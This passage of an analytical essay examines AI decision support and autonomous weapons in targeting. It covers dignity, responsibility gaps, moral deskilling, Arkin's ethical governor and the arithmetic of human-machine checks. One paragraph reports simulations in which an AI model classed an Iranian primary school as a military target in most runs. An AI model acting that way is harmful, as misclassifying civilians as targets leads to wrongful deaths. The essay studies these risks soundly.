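More strikes may not always mean more suffering, since the extra strikes might shorten the war or replace artillery fire that would have flattened the same streets. The volume argument therefore cannot show in advance that AI will increase total harm. Heller similarly argues that decision support reduces civilian harm if it helps soldiers identify targets more accurately than they could alone. But greater accuracy reduces the harm per strike, and total harm could still rise if there are more strikes. Settling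 the question would require comparing the total harm in whole campaigns with an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. Of all the risks from error, the risk from more strikes may be the hardest to reduce through engineering, because better software makes more strikes possible.

### Being killed by a classification

Wrong flags, old data and excessive volume all harm people who should not have been killed. The dignity argument also applies to people whom an enemy may lawfully kill.

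In the fullest version of the dignity argument, Heyns holds that a fighter who may lawfully be killed loses the protection of his life but keeps his other rights, including the right to dignity. An attacker respects that right by treating him as a particular person rather than an object to clear away, which requires someone to consider whether killing him is necessary in this case. The person who programs or activates an autonomous weapon cannot do this, because she decides in advance about people and situations she has not seen. Heyns compares her to a legislature that imposes a mandatory death penalty on everyone who meets certain criteria, so that no judge can weigh the individual case.

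When a human carries out an attack, it must be lawful and the person must also be willing to do it. In December 1943 the German pilot Franz Stigler found a damaged American bomber and escorted it to safety instead of shooting it down. A weapon that fired at everything matching its criteria would have destroyed the bomber. Heyns admits that most people under attack have no real chance of appealing to the enemy's humanity, but he thinks it matters that the chance exists at all.

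Some opponents of autonomous weapons think the case against them must put human dignity first. Rosert and Sauer (2019), in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, worry that a ban based on harm to civilians would imply that machines may kill soldiers as long as civilians stay safe. Better technology could also remove the reason for such a ban by reducing that harm.

One obvious reply to the dignity objection is that older weapons show no more respect. A landmine kills whoever steps on it, and a bomber crew may know nothing about the people below. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins observe in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that critics have struggled to explain why being killed by an autonomous weapon is morally different from being killed by a soldier. Kahn argues in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* that supporters of a ban need a property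 that all autonomous weapons have, that no other weapons have, and that always violates dignity, and that they have not agreed on one. *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (The Strategy Bridge, 2018) questions the concept of dignity itself, citing Remy Debes, the editor of a history of dignity, who argues that the moral idea of human dignity is tenuous and has shallow historical roots.

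Renic and Schwarz answer that the indignity lies in how the attacker selects the target, not in what the missile does to a body. This answer works better for bombs than for mines. A bomber crew may never see its victims, but somebody judged that a particular bridge or trench was worth attacking, whereas nobody judges the person who steps on a mine. Supporters of the dignity argument probably have to condemn mines for the same reason, and many would be happy to. Most countries have renounced anti-personnel mines, although mainly because they kill civilians.

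A harder problem is that following the principle may lead to more civilian deaths. Suppose soldiers would kill 20 civilians in an operation and an autonomous weapon would kill 10. For Heyns, saving those ten lives does not simply outweigh dignity, because the right to life protects a dignified life, not bare survival. Heller finds it ethically problematic to reject a weapon that would spare civilians, and his argument seems stronger here. Dignity may be a good reason to prefer a human decision when the expected harm is similar, but it is hard to see how it could justify ten more deaths.

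The objection applies less strongly to decision-support systems. Heyns requires a person to deliberate somewhere in the process, but not necessarily before every shot. An officer who studies the evidence about a target meets that requirement, but one who approves the target in 45 seconds may not.

### Killing without anger

The roboticist Ronald Arkin based his case for machine restraint partly on the fact that machines don't panic or take revenge. Even Heyns accepts that a robot could move closer to an unknown person and hold its fire where a frightened soldier might shoot. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026) note in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* that drone pilots, who work far from the front, also react more slowly and make errors when they are tired or distressed.

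Renic and Schwarz think this optimism rests on too narrow a picture of atrocity. Soldiers do murder in rage, but officials and soldiers carried out some of the worst killing in history calmly and by procedure, which the philosopher Jonathan Glover called "cold violence". Colonial armies, for example, treated whole populations as targets, and the SS sorted prisoners by coloured triangles. Renic and Schwarz argue that systematic killing wears down the restraints that normally hold people back, and that AI makes killing more systematic, though they do not equate autonomous weapons with genocide.

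Renic and Schwarz draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who in 1973 described three processes that weaken moral inhibitions. One of these, authorization, makes people readier to condone violence once a legitimate authority has approved it. A computer that seems neutral and cleverer than its users can take on some of that authority, even over a general. Renic and Schwarz also think that responsibility spreads so thinly through such a system that it may no longer attach to anyone, which other writers call the responsibility gap.

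*Routinization* breaks the work into small technical tasks. An analyst who confirms labels all day has few occasions to ask whether a strike is right and can concentrate on doing the task properly.

*Dehumanization* reduces victims to members of a category. An American intelligence source said people hunting targets for the drone programme stopped using a man's name and thought of him as a "selector", roughly a search term. Kelman believed dehumanization also damages the people who kill, because they stop seeing themselves as making choices.

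Their article is about autonomous weapons, but Schwarz extends the argument to decision-support systems such as Lavender and Gospel in an interview, Tank's *Elke Schwarz*. The argument may fit these systems even better, because Kelman's processes act on people, and a human-machine team still has people in it, doing repetitive work that a machine assigns.

Heller complains that his critics never explain why machines with no understanding of death would make war more violent. Kelman's account explains much of this, but the evidence for applying it here is mixed. Renic and Schwarz acknowledge in a footnote that dehumanization in the drone programme occurred mainly at the level of policy, and that many accounts of drone warfare stress intimacy with the targets and psychological strain. Physical distance evidently does not always produce emotional distance. Moreover, in the worst historical cases,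 the procedures helped leaders kill whole groups they had already decided to kill, and using a classifier does not create that motive.

The two sides disagree partly because they have different crimes in mind. A machine will not open fire at a checkpoint out of fear, but it also won't refuse an order to fire on refugees. Enemark points out that soldiers have sometimes shown moral courage by disobeying orders. In an army with careful rules, machines would mostly replace soldiers who might shoot out of fear, but if an army's leaders want a massacre, machines would replace the soldiers who might have stopped it.

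### Losing the habit of judgement

A human-machine team is supposed to include a person who can refuse a strike, but those refusals are useful only if the person can tell a bad strike from a good one. The philosopher Shannon Vallor worries that soldiers will lose this ability as machines take over the decisions through which they learn to use force ethically. She calls this danger "moral deskilling" in *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013).

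Her argument starts from Aristotle's view that people acquire good judgement by practice. Officers learn to weigh doubtful targets by making such decisions, seeing the results and being corrected by more skilled officers. They can't learn this from a legal manual alone. If software selects the targets, estimates the damage and recommends the weapon, officers get much less of this practice. Approving or vetoing a proposal takes a narrower set of skills, especially when an officer has only seconds and is watching dozens of drones.

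Vallor then asks how such a person could become qualified to overrule the machine. Supervising a decision well normally requires experience of making similar decisions. The first officers to supervise a new system will have this experience because they did the work before the software arrived, but their successors won't. Human oversight could therefore get worse over 20 years without any change in the rules or the error rate, and an army that tested its supervisors only at the start would miss the decline.

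One can object that combat never left much room for reflection, since soldiers have always had to make snap decisions. Vallor replies that good snap decisions come from long practice, and that even a few people with this skill in the chain of command can prevent a catastrophe. Another objection is that automation often raises skills. Computers freed many office workers from filing and copying for more demanding work, and software that handles routine detections might give analysts more time for difficult cases. Vallor accepts that the outcome depends on how people use each system. In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, Vallor (2014) argues that technology could also improve moral skills, but that market and cultural forces do not currently favour this.

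Vallor's argument is plausible, but it is philosophical and includes no data on how well officers judge targets before and after automation. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence Without Moral Restraints* (Güneysu, 2026) connects deskilling with Kelman's three processes, which clarifies the mechanism but does not test it.

Vallor doubts that simulators are an adequate remedy, because trainees know that nobody dies in them. She would rather limit automation to tasks at which people are consistently and seriously bad, and leave soldiers real decisions elsewhere. Software could also give soldiers more information about what matters morally on the battlefield, or show them afterwards how well their decisions matched the standards they are meant to uphold.

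## Who is responsible when a human-machine team kills the wrong person?

Suppose image-recognition software marks a farmer's grain lorry as a rocket launcher. An officer with 45 seconds to look at the picture approves the strike, and a missile kills the farmer. The supplier had warned the army that its software confuses lorries under tarpaulins with launchers. The commander's staff had lowered the score needed to trigger an alert so that the software would miss fewer launchers, and nobody had told the officer.

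Everyone in this invented case has an excuse. The engineers never chose the lorry, the commander never saw it, and the officer relied on a label she had no time to check. A responsibility gap exists when a machine contributes to a wrong and it would be unfair to hold any person responsible for it.

### The argument in seven steps

The term "responsibility gap" comes from a paper of that name (Matthias, 2004). Ordinarily, the operator is responsible for what happens if a machine works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. Matthias considers this rule fair because the manual lets the operator predict what the machine will do. But nobody can write such a manual for a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that teaches itself which ground is easy to cross and then drives into a hole. The operator never told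 it to go there, and the programmers could not have known what it would learn on Mars.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a similar argument about war. His example is an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. With the operator added, the combined argument runs as follows:

1. A person is responsible for a killing only if she had enough control over it and knew enough to foresee it.
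2. The programmers could neither control nor foresee what the system would do in a place they had never seen.
3. The commander sent the system into battle but did not choose this target.
4. The operator, if there was one, relied on information from the machine that she could not check.
5. The machine cannot bear blame.
6. There are no other candidates, so nobody is responsible.
7. A just war requires that someone can answer for the deaths in it, so armies should not use such systems.

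Sparrow bases the last step of his argument on respect. If nobody accepts responsibility for killing enemies, he writes, "we treat our enemy like vermin". He also holds that the families of those killed are entitled to know who killed them and why. He accepts that accidents happen in any war, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible.

### Testing the steps

Responsibility should require control and foresight, as long as the requirement also covers earlier decisions. A drunk driver may have no control over his car when it crashes, but he did control whether he drank before driving. Similarly, an army decides how long to test its software and how much time an officer gets for each target.

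The argument about programmers holds only for some systems. Sparrow makes an exception for negligence. He adds that makers who disclose a limitation pass the responsibility to whoever uses the system anyway, which would largely clear the supplier in the grain lorry case. The rover keeps learning while it works, but an army can freeze a model before deploying it and measure how often it mistakes lorries for launchers. Engineers would then know the error rate, though not which lorry the model will misidentify next. Matthias dismisses such statistics in a footnote because they do not guarantee against errors. That seems too strict. A company that knows one in a thousand of its heaters will catch fire has to justify selling them, even if it cannot predict which ones will.

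It is harder to say whether the commander is responsible. Sparrow accepts that an officer who fires long-range artillery is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. He thinks the comparison fails for a weapon that really chooses its own targets, because the commander's order no longer determines what it attacks. But the commander still controls the risk, because she decides whether the weapon searches that orchard at harvest time with the alert score set low. A man who drops bricks from a motorway bridge is responsible for hitting a car even though he doesn't choose which one.

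He had no good reason to drop the bricks, whereas the commander was trying to stop rockets from hitting a city. Having to answer for a decision is different from deserving blame for it. A surgeon who loses a patient in a risky operation owes the family an explanation even if she was right to operate. The commander owes the farmer's family at least an explanation, but she deserves blame only if the risk was unreasonable or she neglected precautions. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter from a defence-studies centre, similarly holds that leaders remain responsible for decisions to use force, and that even justified harm leaves an "unavoidable moral remainder". Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command can solve Sparrow's problem.

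Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who can make decisions but cannot fully answer for them. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same comparison. They hold that Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, is plainly responsible for the killings those children carried out. Giving a weapon to someone who isn't competent to use it is negligent, just like giving a learner driver the keys and staying at home. This argument is convincing when the commander knew, or should have known, that the system was not good enough, but it is less helpful when the system passed every reasonable test.

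Requiring an operator's approval doesn't settle who is responsible either. Sparrow expects that this requirement would avoid the problem only until jamming and the pace of battle pushed armies to drop it. He also describes a fighter pilot who sees radar data only as icons that a computer has marked as friend or foe. If an icon is wrong, the pilot makes the final decision on false information. Matthias gives a related example of a cancer-diagnosis program for places with no pathologist, which nobody would need if an expert were there to check every result.

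Few people think the machine could take the blame. Sparrow argues that blame makes sense only where punishment does, and that punishment requires a kind of suffering that people would take seriously. An army could scrap a drone after a massacre, but nobody would feel that the drone had been punished. If engineers built a machine that could suffer in that way, its death would matter as much as a soldier's, so sending it to war would no longer spare anyone.

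The argument is therefore strongest when careful people use a well-tested weapon and it still makes an error nobody could have expected. Errors in decision support, however, often result from choices people made. People chose the alert score, kept the old record in the database and set the 45-second limit. A dozen people each contributed a little, so it is hard to work out how much blame each deserves.

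### Can a death be nobody's fault?

Simpson and Müller accept that robots might kill some civilians without anyone deserving blame, but they deny that this makes it wrong to use them. They compare the robots to a bridge, which engineers build to withstand the loads and floods that a reasonable standard requires. If a once-in-300-years flood destroys the bridge, people may die without anyone being at fault, because the money for a stronger bridge would have done more good elsewhere.

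They call the required reliability a *tolerance level*. For a weapon, it might permit one attack on a civilian for every hundred attacks on fighters. Engineers deserve blame if they build a less reliable weapon, commanders if they use it outside its approved conditions, and governments if they fail to regulate it. If all of them did their jobs, nobody deserves blame for an attack on a civilian within that tolerance level.

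The civilians never agreed to this risk, so an army needs to show that imposing it is fair, and a lower death toll may not be enough. Simpson and Müller borrow an example from the philosopher James Lenman. Suppose 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so about 40 of them will die. One policy halves everyone's risk, so about 20 die. Another cuts the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million, so about 11 die. The second policy saves more lives, but it puts a million people in greater danger to make the others safer.

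Autonomous weapons can look like the second policy, because they protect the army's own soldiers and expose enemy civilians to a new danger. Simpson and Müller reply that their use should be compared with the war that soldiers would otherwise fight. If fewer civilians would die wrongfully with the machines, the civilians gain as well, though less than the soldiers do. Simpson and Müller require that the risk to civilians be lower than it would be with an all-human force, and as low as the technology allows.

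These conditions are sensible but demanding. They require comparing the risk from whole operations, so a more accurate weapon could still fail them if it led the army to carry out many more strikes. The bridge is an imperfect comparison, because the flood was a natural event, whereas the army aimed a missile at the farmer. His family can reasonably ask for more than proof that the error rate was acceptable. Simpson and Müller's view allows for this, since they think the maker of a useful drug may owe compensation to the few patients it harms, even if the maker did nothing blameworthy.

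### The person who absorbs the blame

After a real accident, people usually find somebody to blame, and it may be the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares a person who is blamed for a system they barely controlled to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and two junior pilots had to fly by hand. One of them pulled the nose up and the aircraft stalled. Its angle to the oncoming air then became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. The aircraft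 hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the sensors froze.

American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had started to replace them. Under the certification rules, the autopilot had worked correctly because it had handed over control as designed, so only the pilots were left to blame.

Elish also discusses a case that was still open when she wrote. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. Uber's software had disabled the car's ordinary emergency braking in self-driving mode. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to Reuters' *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023). IoT World Today's *Uber Driver Pleads Guilty in Self-Driving Crash*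 notes that Uber faced no charges. Riess and Sottile's *Uber self-driving car test driver pleads guilty to endangerment* reports that investigators found Vasquez had been watching television on her phone. She did something wrong, so she was not simply a scapegoat, but it still seems unfair that only she was prosecuted when other people had decided to disable the emergency braking and rely on one person to watch for rare failures.

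Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses, which reports attributed to its software. The technicians could not see that the machine had malfunctioned, and the accidents became widely known only after months of inquiries. Elish thinks moral crumple zones, in which operators are wrongly blamed for a system's failure, are most likely to form straight after a highly publicised accident. A mistaken air strike may be such an accident, since pictures of the dead can appear within hours while the software's records stay classified.

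Adding an officer to approve strikes can therefore make the distribution of blame less fair while seeming to solve the accountability problem. Suppose she reviews 480 targets in a shift and 24 are wrong. If she catches half of the errors, she prevents twelve wrongful strikes, which is a strong reason to have her there, but she also approves the other twelve under her own name. Investigators can then stop once they find that she approved the strike, when otherwise they would have had to ask about the software, the alert score and the pace of work. A fairer test is whether a competent officer with the same picture and the same few seconds would probably have noticed the mistake. If not, most of the blame belongs to whoever gave her that job.

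### What overseers feel

An officer's own sense of responsibility also matters, because an officer who thinks the software has already decided may check less carefully. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how responsible overseers felt as software narrowed their options. Other people may judge the overseers' responsibility differently.

The researchers recruited 280 people online and analysed the answers of 274. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos from a self-flying delivery drone. In every video the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving different groups with six, four, two or one to choose from. The correct action stayed available in the first nine rounds. In the tenth, every action led to a crash,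 so that everyone experienced at least one failure. Participants then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale, along with similar statements about the system and its developer.

Participants with one option felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. They also felt they had done less to cause the crash and had understood less about it. The researchers found no significant difference between two, four and six options. Ratings of the developer did not change significantly either. The paper's abstract reports no change in ratings of the AI system, but its results include a significant difference between one option and six.

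People with one option also made the best decisions, because the only action available was the right one. Cutting the options from six to two did not significantly improve decisions. The only restriction that improved performance in this task was the one that weakened people's sense of responsibility.

An officer who can only approve or reject a single recommended target is in a similar position to a participant with one option, but the officer may have a more meaningful choice because rejecting a strike usually spares the people in the lorry. Participants rejected every action in under 2 percent of decisions, and doing so did nothing to save the drone. They were also novices in a simulation where nobody could die, while soldiers have training and may have to explain themselves to a superior or a court.

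The experiment is decent evidence that people feel less responsible when they have a choice in name only, but it cannot show how large the effect would be in a military headquarters. The feeling may also be accurate, since participants with only one option did have less control. If the effect also occurs in a headquarters, the officer could feel little responsibility for strikes that the public will blame on her.

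### Blame, crime and the state

Moral blame depends on what each person knew and could have done. Criminal liability also concerns individuals, but it needs proof of a guilty state of mind. State responsibility concerns the country whose forces broke the law, and it does not require anyone to identify a culprit. Small changes to the grain lorry case alter the three answers in different ways:

| What happened | Moral blame | War crime | State responsibility |
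|---|---|---|---|
| The staff lowered the alert score and the officer had 45 seconds | Mostly the commander and her staff | Probably not, because everyone believed the lorry was a launcher | Yes, if better checks were feasible |
| The commander had reports that many alerts were lorries, and told officers to approve them anyway | Mainly the commander | Quite possibly, because she knowingly accepted the risk | Yes |
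| Everyone took every feasible precaution, but the lorry still looked like a launcher | Probably nobody | No | Probably not, though the state may choose to pay |

An attack is a war crime only if it is wilfully directed at civilians or is indiscriminate, as the legal scholar Marta Bo explains in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026). A failure to take precautions is not a war crime in itself, but a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence that the attacker acted with intent, knowledge or recklessness. Courts have differed on whether recklessness is enough. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted it for attacks on civilians, while the statute of the International Criminal Court normally requires intent and knowledge.

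Preliminary reports attribute the Minab strike to outdated intelligence. Bo thinks the failures before it were so obvious that it would be hard to deny intent or a conscious acceptance of the risk. That inference may go too far, because staff who never looked at a recent picture may have been grossly careless without realising they were putting a school at risk. Criminal law can also punish commanders who fail to prevent crimes by their subordinates, but this doctrine fits autonomous weapons badly because software cannot commit a crime.

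AI can make these cases harder to investigate if nobody can reconstruct why the software recommended a target, but it can also leave better evidence. The Asser Institute notes that targeting platforms let planners choose their datasets and can flag old data. If planners ignored such a flag, an investigator with access to the logs could identify them. Ignoring the flag would breach the duty to take precautions, whether or not it was a crime.

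A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, and Additional Protocol I requires it to pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. This covers many cases in which blame is spread too thinly to justify punishing any individual. But the state owes compensation only if there was a violation, and victims have few ways to force a foreign state to pay.

In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which targeting staff had mistaken for a Yugoslav military supply office. The United States paid compensation, and the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded several others, but nobody stood trial. Compensation gives the victims some help and the state a financial reason to be more careful, but it alone does not meet Sparrow's demand that the families learn who decided to attack and why.

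## Why might a person and a machine together do less wrongful harm than either alone?

People and software make different mistakes in war. A frightened soldier may shoot a driver who is slow to stop at a checkpoint. A recognition model won't do that out of fear, but it may label a grain lorry as a rocket launcher. If each could catch the other's mistakes, the two together might kill fewer people wrongly than either alone. Part of the case for such teams comes from a roboticist who was arguing for robots that could fight lawfully by themselves.

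### Arkin's claim about soldiers

Ronald Arkin of Georgia Tech set out his argument in the 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. Its publisher, Routledge, says the first steps towards robots that behave more ethically than soldiers are within reach. But in a passage on course slides from Tufts University, Arkin says he does not believe an unmanned system could be perfectly ethical in battle.

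Soldiers treat civilians worse than one might hope. Arkin cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, in which only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. About one in ten admitted to mistreating civilians or their property, and soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so. A robot doesn't get angry. It also doesn't need to shoot first to survive, so a commander could order it to wait until a suspicious person opens fire. Being able to wait is probably the bigger advantage, because soldiers who shoot civilians at checkpoints often believe they are in danger.

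Stress can also distort what people see. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Some of the crew believed that a fighter was diving towards them, although the ship's computers showed the aircraft climbing. A program that compared the crew's reports with the altitude data could have warned the captain without having any authority to fire.

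### How the ethical governor works

With funding from the US Army, Arkin's laboratory built a prototype of what he calls an "ethical governor". The name comes from the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. The governor is a piece of software that sits between the program that proposes an attack and the weapon that would carry it out. It works in five steps:

1. The robot's control program proposes an attack. The sensors supply a category for the target, such as "enemy convoy", and a certainty score, which has to exceed a threshold that people set before the mission.
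2. The governor converts the available data into simple true-or-false statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark".
3. It compares these statements with a list of coded prohibitions, which come from the law of war and the orders for the mission. A single match blocks the attack.
4. It checks whether any order requires the attack. If none does, the robot holds its fire, even though no rule forbids shooting.
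5. It estimates the harm from each available weapon and release point, and selects the combination that would destroy the target with the least harm to bystanders. A table gives the most harm that is acceptable for a target of that importance, on a scale from one to five. If every option exceeds the limit or breaks a prohibition, the governor blocks the attack.

After blocking an attack, the governor reports the rule responsible, so that the operator or the planning software can try something else.

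Arkin's team tested the prototype on a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone detected enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy passed between a hospital, a block of flats and a parked taxi. The governor ruled out release points that would have damaged either building and found one that spared both, but the bomb might still have killed the people in the taxi.

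A person can overrule the governor. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a "responsibility advisor" for such weapons and discusses what operator overrides would mean. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that military lawyers would receive a message for later review, which he hoped would discourage illegal attacks. He did not know whether the Pentagon would use the design, and had received "little or no feedback" after handing in the project.

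### Which judgements resist coding

Rules about places are the easiest to code. A hospital has coordinates, and a program can check the blast radius of every strike against them without getting tired. But a hospital can lose its protection if fighters use it to launch attacks, normally after they have ignored a warning, and a person has to decide whether that has happened.

Rules about people are much harder. A man digging beside a road at night might be burying a bomb or clearing a drain, and the law protects him only if he is not taking part in the fighting. A soldier who drops his rifle may be surrendering or reaching for a grenade. The governor does not solve this problem, because its designers explicitly assume that targets are identified accurately, which they expect to be possible eventually. In the funeral scenario, the governor's landmark rule protected the mourners only because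 of where they were standing, and it would not have applied if they had gathered in an ordinary field.

Proportionality is the hardest of all. The prototype's table permits "low" collateral damage for a target of importance two and "high" damage only for a target of importance five. The designers describe these values as purely hypothetical. In a real war, somebody would have to rate the convoy's importance as two and the deaths of a taxi driver and his passengers as low collateral damage. The governor would apply those ratings consistently, but the people who chose them would have done so without seeing the taxi.

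The governor is therefore most convincing as a veto alongside a human one. Software could stop an angry officer from bombing a clinic on the no-strike list, and the officer could stop the software from bombing a wedding it has misclassified as a gathering of fighters. Neither could start an attack without the other. This seems a better use of Arkin's idea than the fully autonomous robot he designed it for, because it doesn't require software to make the judgements that are hardest to code.

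### What each side does better

The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which has produced recognition models for Maven, describes the same division of labour. One of its programmes aims to let machines and analysts each do what they do best, according to the agency's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*.

The machine's clearest strength is the volume of data it can process. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, describes a drone strike that American forces were about to launch when an analyst noticed, after 40 seconds, a shepherd walking into view. When the Maven team later ran its software on the same video, it detected the shepherd in less than a second. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) recounts that during a raid in Somalia, an algorithm found someone hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed.

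These are good examples, but people tend to remember the successes. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the first algorithms in Somalia flickered and picked up everything, so the analysts soon stopped using them. A detector that flags everything will also flag real targets, so its successes alone don't show that it is accurate. Faster analysis also protects civilians only if somebody uses the time saved to look for them.

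A machine can also make a team more consistent. Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026) reports that Cukor, Project Maven's first leader, thinks people are inefficient and tire, and that they do better with help from machines. Software applies the same threshold in the twentieth hour of a shift as in the first, but if that threshold is wrong, the errors continue throughout the shift.

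Better recall of facts might have saved the children at the school in Minab. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, cites satellite images analysed by Amnesty International that show a wall between the school and the neighbouring naval base appearing between 2013 and 2016. Analysts therefore had about ten years to notice it. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that they also missed public information about the school, or failed to add it to the targeting database, and argues that AI would be unlikely to make this error. However, when the testing company Vals AI ran targeting simulations with the model Claude Opus 5.5, the model classed a primary school in Iran as a target in 69 to 72 percent of them, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School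 as a Military Target* (2026). Although these were only simulations, the failure rate is too high to assume that software will notice what people overlook.

People are supposed to be better than machines at judging context and intent. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, gives the example of a child crouching by a road, who could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. A soldier can draw on the time of day, the neighbours' behaviour and what children normally do there. Like Heller, Ramos is more optimistic about autonomous weapons in the air and at sea than in close combat on the ground.

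People also cope better with novelty. Maven models that succeeded 70 percent of the time in Afghanistan managed only 30 percent in the Philippines, according to *Point, click, destroy*, because people there walked in front of green jungle instead of yellow dust. The software also had trouble with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. An analyst who has never seen a tank without a turret can usually still recognize one.

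Supporters sometimes claim too much for human-machine teams. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, and Kraus reports that a member of the Maven team later claimed they would have lived if the Pentagon had put AI on drone cameras sooner. Better software might have spotted the children near the car. But the crew had also mistaken an aid worker's water containers for explosives, and recognising more objects would not necessarily have corrected their belief about what he was doing. Somalia's record also gives the claim little support, since Shabibi found that civilian harm increased after the military introduced Maven there. However, Washington also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, so the software may not have caused the increase.

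### When two heads beat the better one

Complementarity means that a person and a machine perform better together than either does alone. If analysts are already more accurate than the software, the two together have to be more accurate than the analysts alone.

Air Force Times reports that in Pentagon data Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. Airwars gives the example of western Iraq, where weather can change the desert landscape abruptly.

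These figures are out of date. CSIS writes that Maven has improved dramatically since the 2023 and 2024 exercises, which is very likely true given the general progress of AI. But the Pentagon does not seem to have published a newer accuracy rate, and according to Al-Monitor (2026), the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the Iran war. The closest thing to a later figure is Manson's finding that Maven was still producing ten wrong detections per square kilometre long after it arrived in Ukraine. That can't be converted into a percentage without knowing how many detections were right.

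The old figures still show how a team can fail. Suppose an analyst and the software examine the same 100 vehicles, and their errors are independent, so an error by one makes an error by the other no more likely. The analyst identifies 84 correctly. The software is right about roughly 10 of the 16 she gets wrong, so the team would reach 94 if she always knew when to believe it. But the software is also wrong about 34 of the vehicles she gets right. If she switched to its answer in half of the cases where exactly one of them was right, the team would identify only 72 correctly, 12 fewer than she would alone.

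Pairing an analyst with software helps only if the analyst knows when the software is likely to be right. In experiments, people and AI working together have on average done worse than the better of the two alone.

### The arithmetic of two checks

Approving strikes differs from identifying vehicles because an army can require both the machine and the person to agree before a strike. The chance that a civilian object passes both checks is the chance that the machine wrongly approves it multiplied by the chance that the person then accepts the error.

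Suppose a person and a machine, each working alone, would wrongly approve 10 percent of civilian objects as targets. If their errors are independent, the person accepts 10 percent of the machine's false approvals, so 1 percent of civilian objects pass both checks. If she tends to trust the machine and accepts two thirds of its false approvals, 6.7 percent pass, which is still fewer than either would approve alone.

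The second case looks much worse with a less accurate machine. The table shows how many of 1,000 civilian objects would pass both checks. The person working alone would wrongly approve 100 of them.

| Share of the machine's false approvals that the person accepts | Machine wrongly approves 10% | Machine wrongly approves 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent errors) | 10 | 40 |
| Two thirds | 67 | 267 |
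| All | 100 | 400 |

A person who trusts a poor machine approves more than twice as many civilian objects as she would without it. The team does better than the person alone only if the machine's error rate, multiplied by the rate at which she accepts its errors, is lower than her own error rate. With the machine that has a 40 percent error rate, she would have to reject three quarters of its false approvals to do as well as she would alone.

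The number of objects also matters. If the team's rate is 6.7 percent instead of 10 percent, the benefit disappears once the software leads the army to consider about one and a half times as many civilian objects.

Requiring the person and the machine to agree also makes the team miss more genuine targets. If each misses 10 percent, the machine flags 900 out of 1,000 rocket launchers and the person approves 810 of those, so missed targets rise from 10 percent to 19 percent. Some of the missed launchers will fire on a city. A person who approves everything the machine flags returns the miss rate to 10 percent, so a commander who counts only destroyed launchers may see automation bias as an improvement.

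Independence is the hardest condition to meet, and adding people does not guarantee it. In Afghanistan in 2009, radio intercepts suggested to Ramos that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised his men to fire, and two American Rangers were wounded. Such an error would have been very unlikely if the three sources had been independent, but the intercepts had probably led everyone to expect an enemy. Ramos thinks AI that flagged contradictions between sensors might have helped, as long as a person still made the decision.

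An officer who sees only the machine's label and the picture behind it is in a similar position. According to Kraus, one officer described his work with Maven to Manson as "Accept. Accept. Accept." GZERO Media (2026) reports Manson's view that people are losing the ability to cross-check the process because it now moves so fast. The person needs different evidence, and enough time to use it, for the second check to be worth much.

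### Centaurs and minotaurs

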